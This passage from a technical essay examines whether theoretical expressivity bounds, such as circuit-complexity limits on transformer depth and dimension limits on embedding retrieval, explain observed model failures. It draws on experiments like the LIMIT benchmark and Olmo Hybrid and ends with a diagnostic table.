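| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Every 4.8 extra layers doubled the number of moves, while doubling the width added only about seven moves. Going from 23 moves to 55 would take six more layers or, if the fitted line holds that far, an increase in width from 512 to about 11,000. The number of weights can't explain this difference, because doubling the width adds more weights than doubling the depth does.

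The theory predicts this pattern. A depth proportional to log n is enough for n moves. If TC0 differs from NC1, the width at a fixed depth must grow faster than any polynomial in n. The evidence for the width prediction is weaker, because four widths are too few to distinguish exponential growth from a steep polynomial.

The construction and the experiment agree on roughly how fast depth grows with the length of the list, but not on the actual lengths. With 24 layers, the hand-built network can track only 16 moves, far fewer than the trained networks managed. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the trained networks as slightly wasteful, because they used 4.8 layers for each doubling of the length where the construction uses four. But nobody has proved that four is the minimum, and the circuit bound implies only that the depth must grow. The experiment is good evidence that depth limited these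 networks, but weaker evidence that the difference between TC0 and NC1 was the reason, since a network that combines moves in pairs needs more layers for longer lists whether or not the task has a shallower solution.

### Three tasks with sixty moves

Merrill and colleagues had already run a test that can separate these explanations. They compared three tasks, each with 60 possible moves and 60 possible states:

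- *A dial with 60 positions.* Each move turns the dial by some amount, so the order of the moves doesn't matter.
- *Four objects and a dial with five positions.* Each move rearranges the objects, using an even number of swaps, and turns the dial. The order matters, but the task is in TC0.
- *Five objects.* The order matters, and the task is NC1-complete.

The tasks have the same number of moves and states, so the amount to memorise is the same. The training data also included all 3,600 sequences of two moves, so every network saw the full table of how moves combine. For each length, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy.

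If the circuit bound were the cause, transformers should need more layers for longer lists only on the third task. But they also needed more on the second task, as did the state-space models S4 and Mamba. A classical recurrent network solved all three tasks with one layer at every length tested. So did a state-space model whose matrices could depend freely on the input.

Merrill and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the second result. Transformers with a fixed number of layers might be unable to solve the task, even though TC0 circuits can, or a solution might exist but be hard to learn.

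The first reading now looks unlikely, because you can assemble a solution from later work. Each rearrangement of four objects in this task consists of a turn, with three possible values, and a swap, with four:

1. Add up the turns so far and keep the remainder after dividing by 3.
2. Relabel each swap according to the turns that came before it.
3. The order of the relabelled swaps no longer matters, so it is enough to know whether each type has occurred an odd or even number of times.

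The dial needs only a remainder after dividing by 5. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper includes a seven-layer component that, with idealised attention, computes such remainders at any input length. Two rounds of counting and taking remainders should therefore fit in fewer than 20 layers for any number of moves.

The networks may have combined moves in pairs on both tasks. For short lists this takes fewer layers than the fixed-depth method, so it would be a sensible solution even for the easier task. Depth would then limit the networks on both tasks, and the boundary of TC0 would not explain their failures.

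Testing longer lists could show whether the class boundary matters in practice. According to the fitted line for five objects, a 17-layer network handles about 114 moves. Beyond roughly that length, the fixed-depth method should need fewer layers than the pairwise one. If the required depth stopped growing for four objects and a dial but kept growing for five objects, the boundary would matter. If it kept growing for both, the cause would be which methods training finds.

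### Optimising the answer directly

Search systems provide a clear example of step 4. Many of them use an embedding model, which turns each document and each query into a vector of d numbers. The system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a bound on how many different sets of k documents such a system can return:

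1. Suppose every set of k documents has a query that scores those documents at least 2γ higher than all the others. The number γ is called the margin, and all vectors have length 1.
2. Take the queries for two different sets. The first set contains a document i that the second lacks, and the second contains a document j that the first lacks. One query puts i at least 2γ above j, and the other puts j at least 2γ above i. This forces the two query vectors to be at least 2γ apart.
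3. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many sets.

With a margin of 0.1, a typical value in practice, the limit is 11^d for d dimensions. The bound would constrain a system with thousands of dimensions only if queries had to pick out very large sets. For example, being able to return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a million requires at least 3,296 dimensions.

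Weller and colleagues then created LIMIT, a test with queries like "who likes Hawaiian pizza?". Each document is a short list of things one person likes. Each query has two correct answers, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly all the pairs that 46 people can form. The full version adds documents for almost 50,000 other people.

Embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among the top 100 on the full version. With only the 46 relevant people, the best embedding model's top two results contained less than 60% of the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, got every answer right after reading all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt.

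The bound doesn't explain this failure. Forty-six people form 1,035 pairs, and 11³ is 1,331, so the bound no longer applies once the vectors have three dimensions. The models' vectors had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

Since the bound might be too generous, Weller and colleagues also removed language from the problem. They gave every document and query its own vector and adjusted the vectors directly on the test cases, which allows more freedom than any embedding model has. They added documents until the method could no longer represent every pair. Twelve dimensions were enough for all the pairs from 46 documents. Extending the curve they fitted to small cases gives a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

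Real models therefore failed on a collection tens of thousands of times smaller than this method should be able to handle. Weller and colleagues still conclude that dimension fundamentally limits embedding models, a general claim that the theorem supports but the LIMIT scores don't. They acknowledge that the failures on 46 documents suggest other weaknesses.

The scores rose with the number of dimensions, but this may not be real support under step 2, because Weller and colleagues varied the dimension by cutting existing vectors short, and a shortened vector can lose information the model has learned to use. Training a separate model for each dimension is a better test. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) treats the dimension as a controlled variable and studies values below and above the encoder's usual vector length.

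Even the limits from direct optimisation are not true thresholds. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes a classical construction that needs only four dimensions to retrieve any pair, however many documents there are. Number the documents and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents a and b, expand the polynomial −(t − a)²(t − b)² and use its coefficients as the query. The polynomial is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else, so those two documents score highest. (The constant term has no place in the vector, but leaving it out shifts every score equally.)

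The weakness of such constructions is their tiny margin. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar five-dimensional design for vectors of length 1. For 46 documents, its formula guarantees a margin of only about one hundred-millionth, so a very small rounding error could change the results. Bangachev and colleagues also found that training with the sigmoid loss succeeded in far fewer dimensions than training with the objective Weller and colleagues used. The point at which direct optimisation fails therefore depends on how the vectors are optimised as well as on the geometry.

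Dimension can still limit accuracy on other tasks. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) studies comparisons such as whether item A is closer to B or to C. It proves that if the vectors have less than a certain fraction of the dimensions the data require, accuracy can fall to 50%, the same as guessing, regardless of the training method.

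### What the training data can show

Steps 5 and 6 check whether training caused a failure. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a large embedding model on 70% of the LIMIT queries and tested it on the rest. Every relevant document appeared in training. The model learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for the new ones. It had memorised the answers without learning how to match a query to a document.

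A different design learned the task from the same data. It stores a vector for each token instead of one for the whole document, so it can compare individual words. It found 99.8% of the correct documents for the new queries.

Wikum and colleagues also tested whether this pattern holds outside LIMIT. Across 20 datasets, they kept the document vectors fixed and searched for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved over 95% of the correct documents. Trained models rarely retrieved more than 50%, so the geometry of the stored documents was not what limited them.

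Even if a good vector exists for every query, a model of reasonable size may not be able to compute them all, or training may not find a model that can. Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which a small network can compute perfect query vectors, but any learning method that uses only aggregate statistics of the training data needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. The correct documents depend on the parity of certain groups of keywords, so changing one word can change all the answers. This bound on learnability could in principle cause a failure that no bound on expressivity explains.

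Failure to fit the training data is harder to interpret, because either a bound or poor optimisation can cause it. Optimisation is the more likely cause if the inputs are far below the threshold or if suitable weights are known to exist. Such weights are known to exist for parity, for example, but the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it could not fit even their training data.

For step 6, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on queries like those in LIMIT but on different subjects. The share of correct documents among its top ten results rose only from almost zero to 2.8%, so unfamiliar subject matter was not the main problem. Training on the test queries themselves worked, which fits the memorisation that Wikum and colleagues found.

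BM25, an older search method that matches keywords, had scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues attributed this to its very long vectors, which have an entry for every word. In another test, they replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and BM25's score fell by more than 89%. Its vectors were still very long, so its original success must have depended on exact word matches.

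Training also affected the depth experiment. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks could not learn from long lists directly, so they had to start with lists of two moves, then four, and so on. The number of moves that a network of a given depth can solve therefore depends partly on the order of its training examples, and a better training method might raise that number at every depth.

### Do designs that escape the bound work better?

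If the circuit bound holds language models back, models that escape it should do better on real text. *Olmo Hybrid* tests this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a variant of the DeltaNet design that can track permutations, and the rest use ordinary attention. The paper compares this model with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with a very similar training recipe.

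The researchers first trained small networks on a task that combines both abilities. A short program stores a list of bits and five variables that each point to a place in the list, then swaps the variables many times. The network must output the bit that the first variable points to at the end. The hybrid stayed almost perfect at every size tested, while a pure transformer and a purely recurrent network both got worse as the task grew.

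They also reduced the range of the number β in the recurrent DeltaNet layers, which could then average two entries of their state but no longer swap them. The hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, although it could still look up bits perfectly. This is a good example of step 2 because the change affected little besides the ability that the theory identifies.

The purely recurrent network's failure at lookup is less convincing evidence that a bound causes failure. With 128 bits to remember, the network was right 68% of the time. The theoretical explanation is that its state has a fixed size, but 128 bits fit into eight 16-bit numbers, which is far less than the state can hold.

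On real text, the hybrid did better on most measures:

| Measure | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text needed for the same score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 100% | 51% |
| Training text needed for equally good predictions of web text | 100% | 65% |
| Mathematics score after the main training | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code score after the main training | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Code score after a further stage of training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
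| Score on RULER, a test of long texts, at 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

These gains are substantial, but they don't follow the pattern the bound suggests. The paper's main example of a task that needs state tracking is running code in one's head, yet the hybrid was worse at code after the main training and only slightly better later. *Olmo Hybrid* argues that greater expressivity can also help with unrelated tasks, because language modelling consists of many small tasks and a model that can express more of them learns more from the same text.

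Other differences between the two models could also explain the gains. The new layers replaced attention layers limited to the previous 4,096 tokens, so the hybrid gained a longer reach as well as the ability to track state. The longer reach might account for much of the improvement on long texts.

A second set of experiments used smaller models with identical training data. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text. The hybrid used data more efficiently by a statistically clear margin when they assumed the same growth rates for every design, but not when they let the rates vary. The fitted curves also suggest that a purely recurrent model with a billion parameters needs more text than a transformer. The recurrent model's layers can track state too, so that ability alone doesn't make a model learn faster at this size.

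Several companies have adopted hybrid designs, but this is not evidence about the bound either. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all use recurrent layers with the smaller range for β, so those layers can't perform swaps. A direct test would be to train two hybrids with different ranges for β on the same ordinary text, then compare them on tasks that need state tracking and tasks that don't.

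### Thirty swaps at a party

Suppose that in a story, five friends each bring a gift to a party and then swap gifts 30 times. A user asks a 32-layer language model who ends up with Ann's gift and tells it to answer immediately. The model answers incorrectly, and someone attributes the error to the circuit bound.

1. *Threshold.* The hand-built network with 32 layers can track 64 swaps. Trained networks with only 12 layers managed about 55 moves. The story is too short for the circuit bound to be a good explanation, but limited depth could still have caused the mistake if the model learned an inefficient method.
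2. *Resource.* Let the model write down who holds what after each swap. If this helps, try a row of dots instead, which adds computation but no sequential depth. Then compare models that differ only in their number of layers. If depth is the limit, the longest story they can follow should grow roughly exponentially with the number of layers.
3. *Matched task.* Use four friends instead of five. The order of the swaps still matters, but the problem is now in TC0. Allow for the better odds of guessing, which rise from 20% to 25%. If the model does no better than this would predict, the class boundary isn't the reason.
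4. *A solution without learning.* The construction from step 1 already shows that suitable weights exist, at least with idealised attention. Fine-tuning the model on the failed stories would add little, because it could memorise their answers.
5. *Training data.* Fine-tune the model on many new stories that give only the final answer. If it can't fit even stories with five swaps, suspect optimisation. If it fits its training stories but fails on new ones of the same length, suspect generalisation.
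6. *Presentation and supervision.* Replace the names with single letters, and put the question before the story. In another version of the training, start with short stories and have the model predict who holds each gift after every swap, without letting it read those predictions back. If any of these changes helps, the original format or training was at least part of the cause.

The existing experiments suggest that the model never learned an efficient way to combine swaps in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks learned to do so only when they were trained with a target after every move and on lists that gradually got longer. Ordinary text rarely provides either. More layers might help, but only if the model learned to use them during training.

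The table gives the diagnosis that each pattern of results supports.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures begin at the threshold, more of the resource removes them, and a matched task causes no trouble | The bound is the cause | A perceptron of order 1 fails on XOR but can compute AND |
| More of the resource helps, but a matched task inside the class shows the same pattern | The resource is the operative constraint, but the class boundary is not the reason | Transformers tracking five objects, on present evidence |
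| The model can't fit its training data, although suitable weights exist | Optimisation | Parity |
| The model fits its training data but fails on new inputs of the same size | Generalisation | Embedding models on LIMIT |
| The model fails only on longer inputs, and a different position encoding helps | Length generalisation | Nested brackets beyond the training length |
| Rewriting the same input removes the failure | Tokenisation or input format | Counting the letters in "strawberry" |
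| The bound has no known threshold, and no construction covers the failing size | Undecided | A state-tracking failure on a list longer than any known construction can handle |
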